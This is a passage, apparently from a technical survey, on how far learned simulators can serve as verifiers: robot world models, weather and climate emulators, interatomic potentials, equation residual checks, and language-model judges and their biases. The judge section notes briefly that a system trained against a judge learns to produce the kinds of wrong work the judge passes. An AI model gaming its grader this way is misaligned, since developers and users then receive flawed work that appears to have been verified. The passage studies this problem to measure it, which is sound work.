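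With a plain success rate instead of the 0–5 score, the correlation falls to 0.901. This estimate is also imprecise because it comes from only eight policies. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.98, compared with about 0.94 to nearly 1 for the 0.989 result.

The judge, GPT-4o, also scored too high, averaging about one point above people on about 100 rollouts that both scored. It sometimes counted a rollout as a success when nothing in the scene had changed. Replacing GPT-4o with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a correlation of 0.944, so the ranking does not depend on one judge.

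Jeon and colleagues also edited the opening images to place the robot in a spacecraft, a mine tunnel, an operating room and other settings where real tests would be difficult. The scores still correlated at 0.970 with the RoboArena leaderboard, which records performance in ordinary rooms. The experiment therefore shows that the edits barely changed the simulated ranking. Nobody has checked whether the same policies would rank in that order in a real mine tunnel. The Veo study's rebuilt scenes are better evidence about unfamiliar settings, although its changes were milder.

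### Right averages from wrong verdicts

A simulator's success rates can correlate almost perfectly with real ones even if it often misjudges single attempts. Suppose that, for every policy, a simulator passes 80% of the attempts that would succeed in reality and 30% of those that would fail. Its success rate for each policy is then 30% plus half the real rate. With enough rollouts, the simulated and real rates fall on a straight line, so the correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0.

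| Real success | Simulated success | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 77% |
| 40% | 50% | 36% |
| 80% | 70% | 9% |

Between 22% and 29% of this simulator's verdicts are wrong, depending on the policy. These errors don't change the ranking of the three policies, because the same kinds of error occur for every policy and average out over many rollouts. A developer could therefore use the simulator to choose correctly among them, but three in four of the passes it gives the weakest policy are wrong.

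Real systems show this pattern. *ProWorld* (2026) describes a world model whose simulated success rates correlated with real ones at r = 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task. On the same test, Ctrl-World reached 0.33 and Cosmos 3 Nano 0.67. The best-fit line for ProWorld's results is y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y the simulated one, both in per cent. By that line, a policy that always fails on real robots would score about 11% in simulation, and one that always succeeds would score about 93%. The simulated scores are therefore too high for policies below about 58% real success and too low for better ones.

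Even a perfect simulator would sometimes give a different result from the one real trial it was paired with, because a real robot can succeed at a grasp once and fail on the next attempt from the same position. Repeating both the simulated and the real attempt from each starting position would separate this chance variation from simulator error. If that error is stable, a developer can use a small set of real trials to correct the simulated success rate statistically.

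### Optimism bias

Optimism bias, a world model's tendency to show success after actions that should fail, is one of the more dangerous errors for a verifier. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measures it as the share of such actions for which the generated video shows the task completed, which is the false-pass rate.

They began with recorded movements that completed a task and altered them in one of six ways:

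- halving the commands that close the hand;
- opening the hand in the middle of carrying;
- shifting the hand's movements earlier, so that it lets go too soon;
- shaking the arms during contact;
- tilting the wrists by about 46 degrees;
- extending the reach by 30%, so that the hand overshoots the object.

The opening image stayed the same. For the models that take written instructions instead of motor commands, the researchers described the failure in words, for example an attempt to lift an apple with 0.1 newton of grip force. A vision-language model judged whether the video showed the failure, after the researchers had checked such judges against human annotations.

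Nine of the 12 model configurations showed success in more than half of the cases that should have failed, including all six that take motor commands and that a robot policy can therefore drive directly. The best of those six, the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo, showed the failure in 48.7% of these cases. The 14-billion-parameter version did so in 12.8%.

Wan 2.1, a general video generator that takes written instructions, had the highest score, 87.2%. That score makes it look better than it is, because Wan 2.1 showed the task completed only 58% of the time when the instructions described a correct attempt. A model that often fails to show success will score well on a test of showing failures, so the two rates need to be considered together.

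Yang and colleagues trace the bias to the training data. Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, because developers leave out or discard failed ones. If almost every recording that opens with a hand near an apple ends with the apple in the crate, a model can predict the ending from the opening image while paying little attention to the movements in between. They express this as

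p(v | o, a) ∝ p_prior(v | o) · p_residual(v | o, a),

where v is the video, o the opening image and a the actions. The first factor captures how scenes like this one usually end, and the second captures how the actions change the outcome. If the first factor strongly favours success and the second is weak, an action that should drop the apple has too little influence to change the ending.

Further training of the small DreamDojo model on recordings from one humanoid robot raised the share of ordinary tasks it completed from 14% to 92%, but lowered the share of failures it showed correctly from 48.7% to 23.1%. The training made the model better at following instructions, which is the usual standard, but worse as a verifier.

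Other groups have tried to fix this by adding failures to the training data. In *ProWorld*, the fitted line before the addition was y = 0.76x + 18.41, so a policy that never succeeds would have scored about 18%, compared with 11% afterward. The correlation rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports a baseline model that generated successful completions after failed grasps. Extra training to make the video follow the actions reduced the model's average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points. *DreamTrue* used a physics-engine simulator as the reference, and its policies' actions were fixed in advance.

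*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) combines videos of human hands with training on how attempts fail. Its world model estimated the success rates of six RoboArena policies with r = 0.983 and an MMRV of 0.002, over 90 matched sessions per policy. The model replayed the actions from those sessions, so the result doesn't show how well it would do in a closed loop.

One weakness of *MIRABENCH* is that it assumes the altered movements would fail. The researchers chose changes that should prevent success under basic physics, but a hand that closes with half the usual command might still hold a light object, so the true rates of optimism bias may be somewhat lower. This can't explain why the same altered movements produced many more false successes after the extra training.

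The Veo study found the opposite error, with simulated success rates below the real ones. Both errors can occur in one model, because visual breakdowns turn some good attempts into failures and a bias toward predicting success makes some bad ones appear to succeed. The net error depends on how good the policies are. WorldGym's results suggest that familiarity matters too, since its scores were too low for familiar actions and too high for unfamiliar ones. Familiarity doesn't fully explain the Veo results, though, because the simulated rates stayed too low even in the edited scenes. Since the direction of the error can vary, developers have to measure it for the policies and scenes they care about.

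### Why, where and when policies fail

A success rate doesn't tell developers what to fix. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. Its main experiments used RoboTwin, a physics-engine simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference, with 20 tasks, five policies and 50 attempts for each combination. A smaller test used a real humanoid robot. A physics engine only approximates reality, but it let the researchers repeat attempts from the same starting scenes to find out how much of any disagreement was due to chance.

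They first compared success rates. For each task, they calculated the correlation between real and simulated success across the five policies, then averaged over tasks. Rerunning the reference simulator gave an average correlation of 0.942. The best of the seven world models, DW05, reached 0.597, and two had negative correlations.

| Work | What it compared | Reference | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jeon and colleagues, 0–5 score | 8 policies, averaged over many tasks | real leaderboard | 0.989 |
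| Jeon and colleagues, success rate | 8 policies, averaged over many tasks | real leaderboard | 0.901 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 policies, with replayed actions | real robots | 0.983 |
| *ProWorld* | 12 combinations of policy and task | real robots | 0.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues, best of 7 models | 5 policies within each task | physics engine | 0.597 |

Differences in study design explain part of the gap. Jeon and colleagues averaged more than 500 rollouts per policy over a wide range of tasks, so a simulator that favours one policy on cups and another on towels could still get the overall order right. Zhang and colleagues compared policies within a single task, where such errors don't cancel. The rows also cover different world models, so we can't tell from the table how much of the gap comes from the test design and how much from the models.

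Within-task agreement matters to a developer who wants to know which policy folds towels best, and to anyone using the simulator to decide whether a particular job is safe to hand over to a robot.

Agreement on the causes of failure was weaker still. Zhang and colleagues divided failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the object. The models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 points when the reference was rerun.

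They also recorded the stage of the task at which each attempt failed. In one block-arranging task, a policy failed at grasping the small block in 66% of reference attempts and at placing a block in 16%. In the DreamDojo model, it failed at grasping in 6% and at placing in 46%. A developer who trusted the model would have spent time improving the policy's placing when the problem was its grasping. None of the seven models had an average correlation for failure stages above 0.095, while a rerun of the reference gave 0.903.

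The last experiment is the most relevant to safety. Zhang and colleagues looked for boundaries, which are pairs of nearly identical scenes where a policy's success rate differs by at least 30 percentage points. For example, a bottle might be turned slightly further in one scene than in the other. They found 60 such pairs in RoboTwin and ran all seven world models on each. In 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%), the world model showed a smaller change in success rate than the reference did.

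In one case, turning a bottle from −60 to −80 degrees cut a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Of the seven models, four predicted that the policy would improve, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 percentage points.

Because the researchers selected pairs with large changes, any noisy simulator would tend to show smaller ones, but noise alone doesn't explain the size of the gap. On average, the models were off by 46 to 72 percentage points in the size of the change, depending on the model and on whether the scenes differed in position, orientation or size. A rerun of the reference simulator was off by 2 points or less. A verifier with this weakness would make a policy that is safe in only part of a range of conditions look safe in all of it. A high correlation across policies doesn't rule this out, because the easy scenes alone can produce it.

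### What makes a world model a good evaluator

Ma and colleagues studied which properties predict good policy evaluation. Their benchmark, WMBench, contains 2,989 recorded attempts at eight tasks, about half with a human operating the robot and half from policies that sometimes failed. They also took 324,000 short segments of generated video from a public contest with more than 100 teams. A complete attempt consists of 20 to 30 segments, so these make up roughly 11,000 to 16,000 attempts. Annotators scored each generated attempt from 0 to 3, mainly on whether its outcome matched the real one.

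The researchers then checked which automatic video measures tracked the human scores. The strongest correlations were for whether objects kept their appearance (0.88), whether the perspective was plausible (0.86) and whether the video followed the instruction (0.84). Background stability correlated negatively with the human scores (−0.45). A model that ignores the robot's actions and generates a still picture would score perfectly on this measure. A vision-language model's rating of physical contact had almost no correlation with the human scores (−0.11).

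Part of the apparent value of realistic video comes from how people scored the attempts. An attempt with the correct outcome received 3 if the video was realistic and 2 if it was distorted, so visual quality raised the score directly. Ma and colleagues conclude that following the actions over long rollouts matters more than short-term realism, and their model-design experiments support this better than the correlations do.

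Those experiments compared ways of giving the robot's actions to the video model. With no action input, the model scored 0.158 on a measure of how closely the generated arm followed the real one. Supplying the actions through a side channel, the way video generators usually receive text, raised the score only to 0.162. Drawing the planned movements as maps aligned with the image and feeding them in alongside the video raised it to 0.353. Keeping a memory of earlier frames also made 40-second rollouts much more faithful.

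More data and bigger models helped less predictably. Adding general videos of physical events to the team's robot recordings raised the average score across several video measures from 0.565 to 0.614. Adding recordings from other robots raised it to 0.594, but lowered the score for how accurately the arm followed commands from 0.257 to 0.148. A general video model with 22 billion parameters did worse than one with 5 billion.

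Ma and colleagues used these findings to build their own model, GigaWorld-1. In closed-loop tests on four tasks, the success rates it predicted were closer to the real robot's than those from three contest entries, which often overestimated success. Ma and colleagues still list underestimating failures during contact as a problem to solve.

Contact has been the weak point in most of these studies, and one promising approach is to train on more than images. *Physical Canvas* (2026) presents a world model that uses touch as well as vision. Across four tasks and three policies, adding training signals about the physical state of the scene raised the model's average within-task correlation with real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89, with people judging the real attempts. The gains were largest for handling test tubes and blocks, and smallest for a Rubik's Cube, where the model already scored close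 to the maximum without these signals.

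## Can learned physics emulators replace the solvers they imitate?

A solver is a hand-built program that works through the equations of a physical system in small steps. Emulators, learned simulators that imitate solvers or physical records, now forecast everyday weather better than the best solvers, in a tiny fraction of the computing time. They haven't replaced solvers, because developers still need solver output to train them and because they do worst in conditions missing from their training data. When the governing equation is known, a computer can check an emulator's answer against it, a safeguard that isn't available for a video of a kitchen.

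### How an emulator learns, and why it is fast

A weather solver divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses the laws of motion and heat to compute how the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box change over the next few minutes. These time steps have to be short because the calculation becomes unstable if a disturbance can cross a whole box in one step.

An emulator learns these changes from examples. During training, a neural network receives the state of the atmosphere at some past moment and predicts the state several hours later. The training program compares the prediction with the historical record and adjusts the network to shrink the error. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate*, write the prediction as

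x̂(t + Δt) = x(t) + f(x(t), x(t − Δt), …),

where x is the global state, f is the network and Δt is the time step, often between 6 and 24 hours. The network predicts the change, which the program adds to the present state. Feeding each prediction back in gives a rollout of many days.

Weather emulators trained on historical data usually use ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). ERA5 combines observations with short runs of the centre's physics-based model, so even these emulators learn partly from a solver.

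According to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026), trained weather emulators can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than modern solvers. Part of the speedup comes from longer time steps. An emulator with six-hour steps needs 60 of them for a 15-day forecast, while a solver with ten-minute steps would need 2,160. Beucler and colleagues add that an emulator can predict only the variables forecasters want, at the resolution they need, whereas a solver has to track the full state of the atmosphere.

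Emulators trained for the lowest average error blur uncertain forecasts. If a storm might turn left or right, they predict a weak smear between the two paths. Newer emulators avoid this by producing an ensemble, a set of forecasts that each follow one plausible future. Some use diffusion, as video models do. Others train on a score that rewards an ensemble whose spread matches the range of real outcomes.

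### Weather, the most favourable case

ECMWF put its emulator, AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version on 1 July. *Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that AIFS's errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower than those of the centre's physics-based model. Its precipitation forecasts are about 10% better, which gives an extra half-day to a day of warning. It also places tropical cyclones more accurately, but makes them too weak. A second version, announced alongside a major upgrade of the physics-based model (ECMWF, 2026), went live on 12 May 2026 with the centre's first data-driven forecasts of waves and snow cover. ECMWF reports that its errors in wave height are around 10% lower than the upgraded solver's.

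These numbers deserve more trust than most claims about learned simulators. They compare the emulator with one of the world's strongest solvers, and the organisation that publishes them runs both systems. Every forecast also gives a paired trial, because a weather centre can check both systems against observations that arrive a few days later and could not have been in the training data. This is easier than testing a robot, where the team has to reset a table and watch an arm. AIFS runs four times a day, so a year yields about 1,460 forecasts to check.

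Such constant testing reveals gradual decline as well as outright failure. ECMWF's advisory committee noted that AIFS and several similar emulators had lost a little skill over the previous 12 months. According to the centre's documentation, the final stage of training for the second ensemble version used its more recent analyses, from 2018 to 2024.

Beucler and colleagues caution that emulators have changed the role of solvers but still need them. Nearly all emulators depend on physics-based models for training data and for the starting state of each forecast, so if the solvers deteriorated, the emulators eventually would too.

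### Storms and records outside the training data

Daily testing is a poor check on events that almost never happen. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* using the emulator FourCastNet. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. To create one, they removed every sample with a tropical low below 988 hectopascals, roughly a Category 3 cyclone or stronger, from the 1979–2015 training data. They trained a control version on data that kept the strong storms but had the same number of samples removed at random.

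They then tested both on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018–2023 (those with a pressure below 970 hPa in these data). The control forecast them fairly well. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, the cyclones stopped strengthening near the limit of the training data, and their pressure barely fell below 980 hPa. If the starting state already contained a storm beyond that limit, this version forecast that it would weaken.

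The two versions were about equally accurate on ordinary weather and on Category 1–2 storms, and nothing in the output indicated a problem. Someone using the first version to check an evacuation plan or a sea wall would have got a false pass, because the simulated storm would have been too weak to expose the flaw.

Emulators trained without strong storms in just one ocean basin did much better on Category 5 storms there than those trained without strong storms anywhere. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, one matched the emulator trained on all the data. It had evidently learned from similar storms in other basins. Storms outside the tropics didn't help, although many had equally low pressure, because a different mechanism drives them. Checking that each variable lies within its training range is therefore not enough to tell whether a case resembles what the emulator was trained on.

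Emulators show the same weakness on real weather records. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, collected about 249,000 local records for heat, cold and wind in 2020, each more extreme than anything at the same place in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. Over the whole year, the emulators GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi generally did better than ECMWF's solver, except Pangu-Weather on temperature. On the records, the solver was more accurate at almost every lead time. The emulators' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their predictions had a soft ceiling. They also tended to err on the same events, so agreement among them would be weak evidence that a forecast is right.

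Those three emulators each give a single forecast. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer emulators that produce ensembles, with better results. For about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. Another emulator, GenCast, did so for 78%. But both tended to underestimate peak winds, and the solver's were closer to the reference.

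This fits the earlier findings because the large-scale winds that steer a cyclone are common in the training data, whereas its strength depends on a small and rare core. ERA5 itself underestimates peak winds, and emulators inherit the error. Beucler and colleagues show that a small additional model can recover much of the missing intensity from the forecast conditions around the storm. None of these results cover cyclones stronger than any in training, so they don't contradict the result from the altered training sets.

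### Small disturbances, natural and crafted

In the atmosphere, a tiny disturbance grows fastest at small scales, such as inside thunderstorms, and then spreads to larger ones. The smaller the disturbance, the faster it grows at first, so increasingly precise measurements add less and less forecasting time. Most emulators do not reproduce this butterfly effect. When Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, started emulators from slightly different states, the forecasts drifted apart at the same slow rate however small the difference.

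They blame the training data, because snapshots taken hours apart on a coarse grid leave out the fast, small processes through which errors grow. To test this, they used Lorenz 96, a toy model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables coupled to 256 fast ones, and trained 12 networks of identical design on data with different levels of detail. The network trained on the full data showed error growth like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse than those of the network trained on the coarsest data.

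Pangu-Weather, which has separate networks for different time steps, showed the same trade-off. The 24-hour network gives skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, but small disturbances grow slowly in it. In the 1-hour network, disturbances grow much as they do in a solver, but the forecasts are skilful for only 2.0 days.

Emulators thus forecast so well partly because they lack the butterfly effect, but this is a flaw in a verifier. If an engineer tested a plan's robustness by slightly changing the starting conditions and rerunning the simulation, the emulator would show outcomes that differ too little. The robot world models that understated the difference between two nearly identical scenes erred in the same direction.

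Ensemble emulators, which are trained to produce a realistic spread of outcomes, have only partly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues ran four of them for five days from one date in June 2021. At large scales, the spread grew realistically in all four. NeuralGCM-ENS, which combines a physics-based core with learned parts, began with disturbances at the 400-kilometre scale that were more than ten times weaker than the solver's and did not catch up. The three purely learned emulators had a realistic amount of energy at each scale but did not transfer it correctly from small scales to large ones. One starting date is a narrow basis for comparing the four.

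*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) showed that small, deliberately chosen changes to the starting data can make GenCast, a learned weather model, produce false forecasts of extreme weather. The researchers worked backwards through the model to find the changes that would alter the forecast most, and kept them below the influence they estimated for a single satellite. For 100 randomly chosen populated places, changes made two days ahead were enough on average to produce a false forecast of extreme wind, heat or rain. At the largest size allowed, the forecast temperature rose by 24.6 °C. In other runs, they removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast and moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted landfall away from New Orleans. A detector working under ideal conditions caught fewer than 3.1% of the alterations.

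The attack needs full access to the network, but developers have published most leading weather emulators. Sensitivity to small changes is not in itself a mistake, since the real atmosphere is sensitive too. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a similar search to find small changes to the starting conditions that turned Hurricane Fiona of 2022 into a storm with a track like Hurricane Sandy's. Such searches could help emergency planners prepare for storms nobody has seen. Running a physics-based model from the same altered conditions would help show whether the emulator's forecast reflects the atmosphere or a quirk of the network. Such quirks matter even without an attacker, because a policy trained inside an emulator can find them by accident.

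### Climate runs of forty years and more

Climate emulators run the same step-by-step prediction over simulated decades. They are meant to reproduce weather statistics, such as average rainfall, so errors on individual days don't matter. A run is stable if it neither blows up nor drifts into impossible states.

Stability is no longer the main obstacle. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models, each of which simulated October 1978 to December 2024 five times. For an emulator with a six-hour step, such as ACE2.1-ERA5, each run is about 67,500 consecutive predictions. Most of the models had smaller average biases than GFDL-CM4, a conventional physics-based model. However, the comparison favoured them because it measured bias against ERA5, on which they had all trained. They also received observed sea-surface temperatures throughout, which helps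 to keep a simulated climate close to the real one.

The organisers left out carbon dioxide as an input because its concentration rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when the major El Niños occurred. Sea temperatures carry much of the warming signal, but several models still underestimated atmospheric warming.

The models disagreed most when the organisers made the sea surface 2 °C or 4 °C warmer everywhere. Physics-based models predict that land then warms more than the sea. A few emulators came close to this, but three of the eight predicted that parts of the land would cool, which is implausible. An emulator can therefore run stably and still be badly wrong about how the climate responds to warming, which is what climate scientists most want to know. *No Epoch Like the Present* (2026) is consistent with this, describing methods for stability as well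 developed and climate emulation as a problem of predicting conditions outside the training data.

*Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response* (2026) ran an ocean emulator under the conditions of 6,000 years ago and compared it with a numerical model's simulation of that period. The emulator captured the large-scale patterns and the seasons but was less accurate in the ocean interior. Further training that lowered its average error did not always improve its results on this test, so a developer who chose the version with the lowest error could have picked one that was worse at simulating a different climate.

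Beucler and colleagues point out that an emulator's agreement with a physics-based model shows fidelity to that model, which may be wrong about the Earth. Nobody can check either one against a climate that hasn't happened yet. Weather and climate emulators are built in much the same way, but weather forecasts are easy to test because we can compare them with the weather that follows.

### Fluid flow and weak baselines

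Engineers also train emulators, often called surrogates, on solver output for problems such as air flowing over a wing. The solvers solve partial differential equations, which relate changes in space to changes in time. A trained surrogate can estimate the flow for a new shape in a fraction of the solver's time.

Published speed-ups in this field are unreliable. In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, McGreivy and Hakim (2024) reviewed 76 articles that applied machine learning to a fluid-related equation and claimed to beat a standard numerical method. Of these, 60 (79%) compared the new method with a weak baseline. They also found widespread reporting bias, so failures are under-represented in published work.

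A baseline can be weak because the solver is inefficient or because it runs at a much higher accuracy than the network achieves. Suppose a solver needs 100 seconds for an answer with 0.01% error and 1 second for one with 1% error. A network that takes 0.1 seconds and has 1% error is 10 times faster at equal accuracy, but comparing it with the 100-second run would suggest it is 1,000 times faster. Training also uses compute. If a developer runs the solver 10,000 times to produce training examples, the surrogate saves no compute until engineers have used it on more than 10,000 designs.

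### Interatomic potentials for materials

Scientists predict whether a new material will hold together or conduct ions by simulating how its atoms move. At each step they need the energy of the current arrangement, and the forces follow from how that energy changes as atoms move. Quantum-mechanical calculations supply accurate energies, but the computing time they need rises steeply with the number of atoms. A learned interatomic potential is an emulator trained on such calculations. "Universal" potentials cover a large part of the periodic table, so a laboratory can apply them to a new compound without training a potential from scratch.

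*Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) reports that these potentials are accurate enough for many applications. It introduces a benchmark of simulated atomic motion outside the training data, which earlier benchmarks were not designed to test. *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a systematic softening away from familiar materials, in which the predicted energy surface is too flat and atoms seem easier to move than they are. A search for battery materials, which need ions to move easily, could therefore pass candidates whose ions are stuck. Developers reduce the bias by training the potential further on quantum calculations for the material in question.

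A potential with reliable uncertainty estimates could send doubtful cases back to the quantum calculation. *Towards Out-of-Distribution Uncertainty Quantification for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials via Pre-Training* (2026) reports how well three kinds of uncertainty estimate for MACE-MP-0, a universal potential, correlate with its actual error on seven other datasets, with two choices of training data. A useful estimate would have a correlation near 1. The 42 correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.41, and 20 were negative, which means the estimated uncertainty tended to be slightly lower where the error was larger. Similarly, the emulator in the cyclone experiment gave no sign that it had left familiar conditions.

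### Checking an answer against the equation

Where the governing equation is known, a computer can check an emulator's prediction by substituting it into the equation and calculating how much the two sides differ, so nobody has to rely on the emulator's own confidence. Measuring this difference, called the residual, doesn't require the correct answer and usually takes far less computation than solving the equation.

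Suppose a metal rod is heated evenly along its length, with both ends held at 0 °C. Three points divide it into four equal parts. The heating is strong enough that, once temperatures settle, the heat equation requires each point to be 25 degrees hotter than the average of its two neighbours. An emulator predicts 75, 90 and 75 degrees at these points.

| Point | Predicted | Average of neighbours + 25 | Residual |
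|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 70 | +5 |
| Middle | 90 | 100 | −10 |
| Third | 75 | 70 | +5 |

The residuals show that the prediction is wrong. The correct temperatures are 75, 100 and 75, which satisfy the rule exactly.

A small residual can still come with a large error. If the same rod is divided into 100 parts, each point has to be only 0.04 degrees hotter than the average of its neighbours. If a prediction misses this rule by 0.01 degrees at every point, always in the same direction, the misses add up along the rod, and the middle is wrong by 0.01 × 50 × 50 = 25 degrees. On the coarse rod, the same residual would mean an error of 0.04 degrees in the middle.

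In this case, comparing the residual with the heating would reveal the problem, since 0.01 is a quarter of 0.04. That comparison fails for systems that resist much more strongly in one direction than in another. For example, a machine mounting might move 1 mm lengthwise under 1,000 newtons and 1 mm sideways under 1 newton. A load that applies both forces moves it 1 mm in each direction. If an emulator predicts 1 mm lengthwise and 11 mm sideways, the forces are out of balance by only 10 newtons, or 1% of the load, but the predicted sideways movement is 11 times too large.

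The check also has to include the boundary and starting conditions. A prediction that is 50 degrees too hot everywhere in the rod, including the ends, still satisfies the rule at every point in between. In problems that change over time, small residuals at each step can build up into large errors over a long run.

Only partial checks are possible for weather, because an emulator jumps hours at a time, and clouds and other processes smaller than a grid box have no exact equation on that grid. Sun and colleagues tested one relation that strong cyclones should obey, a balance between wind speed and the change in pressure towards the centre. The storms in ERA5 satisfied it. FourCastNet's forecasts broke it within about 200 kilometres of the centre, as much in the version that forecast Category 5 storms fairly well as in the one that couldn't. The test correctly showed that the forecasts were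 unphysical, but it would not have helped a forecaster choose between the two versions.

A more dependable check is to run the solver on the few candidates that matter. Suppose a solver takes an hour per design and an emulator takes a second. Running the solver on 100,000 designs would take over 11 years on one machine. The emulator can score them all in about 28 hours, and the solver can then check the best 100 in another 100 hours. If the emulator overrates a bad design, an hour-long solver run will expose the error before the design is used, provided the solver itself is accurate enough.

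The rerun doesn't recover good designs that the emulator wrongly rejected. These may include the most unusual designs, which lie furthest from the training data. Engineers can estimate how many good designs they are losing by also running the solver on a random sample of the rejects.

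## Can a language model judge work that no program can check?

Medical advice, research reports and proofs written in ordinary English have no test suite, so developers increasingly use language models to grade them. A model judge costs far less than an expert and can grade millions of attempts. On some tasks, the best judges now agree with experts about as often as experts agree with each other. They still pass a substantial share of wrong work, and a system trained against a judge tends to learn to produce the kinds of wrong work that the judge passes.

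### Comparing answers, scoring them and finding errors

The simplest judge compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a language model altered to output a single score, until its scores predict the choices. If answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the usual formula gives the chance that A is picked as 1/(1 + e^(r_B − r_A)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being picked. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce higher-scoring answers.

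Another kind of judge scores one answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for that question. For a medical question, the criteria might include naming the likely cause and warning about a drug interaction. The judge marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward is the weighted share met:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets only the first and last criteria earns 0.7. In GRPO, a common training method, the policy writes a group of answers to the same question, and training strengthens those that score above the group's average. As in ranking, overrating every answer equally does no harm, but a judge that overrates long answers makes the policy write longer ones.

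Verifiers trained to find errors suit long proofs, where one wrong step can invalidate the whole argument. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a verifier that labels each step of a proof as correct or incorrect before giving an overall verdict. Its training reward for the steps multiplies the share of correct steps it accepts by the share of incorrect steps it flags. If a proof has two incorrect steps and the verifier flags one, with no false alarms, the reward is 0.5. Accepting every step earns zero, as does flagging every step, so the verifier can't score well by always giving the same label. Once trained, such a verifier can supply the reward for a model that writes proofs.

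### How often judges agree with experts

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine companies on several sets of paired answers. MT-Bench records which of two chatbot answers human experts preferred. JudgeBench has 350 items, including mathematics and coding problems, each labelled with the objectively correct answer. The table shows five of the judges.

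| Judge | Released | Agreement on MT-Bench | Agreement on JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 points |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 points |

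Newer judges are much better at telling which answer is correct, but hardly better at predicting which one people prefer. A plausible reason is that people's preferences differ, which limits how well any judge can match them. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, so a developer can't choose a judge for one task by its record on another.

Raw agreement overstates how good a judge is, because two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (p − c)/(1 − c), where p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51 on MT-Bench. The correction for chance doesn't fully explain such low values, since 85% raw agreement between two equally common verdicts would give a kappa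 of 0.70. The raw figures leave out pairs that people called ties, and the kappas probably include them, which would lower the scores of judges that rarely declare a tie. On JudgeBench, the best kappa was 0.875.

Experts often disagree on open-ended work, so a language model judge can agree with them as often as they agree with each other without being very reliable. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), five experts compared each of 10 pairs of AI-written research reports. A GPT-5.5 judge agreed with an expert 68% of the time, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. With only 10 pairs, the judge's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

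*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of 134 studies, found moderate to strong agreement between language models and experts in many settings, but large differences between tasks, rubrics and models. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), specialists and language models made the same blinded comparisons of AI answers to clinicians' questions. The model judges generally picked the same best system as the specialists but ranked the others differently. Their correlation with the specialists averaged 0.467 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8. The model judges also reported more lopsided wins than the specialists did, so a developer who relied on them would have been too confident about which system was better.

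### Position, length and style

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. Norman and colleagues showed each model every pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the first answer's win rate was from 50%. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small open model. Large recent models usually did better than small cheap ones, but GPT-5.4 was more biased than GPT-4o.

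*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, found that judges still favoured the first answer on every criterion and in every language. When they compared overall quality, they picked whichever answer came first in 16.4% of comparisons and whichever came second in 5.4%. Running the judge in both orders and discarding verdicts that change largely solves this, but doubles the number of judge calls. Repeating a comparison in the same order doesn't help. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts every time and still had position biases of more than 10 points.

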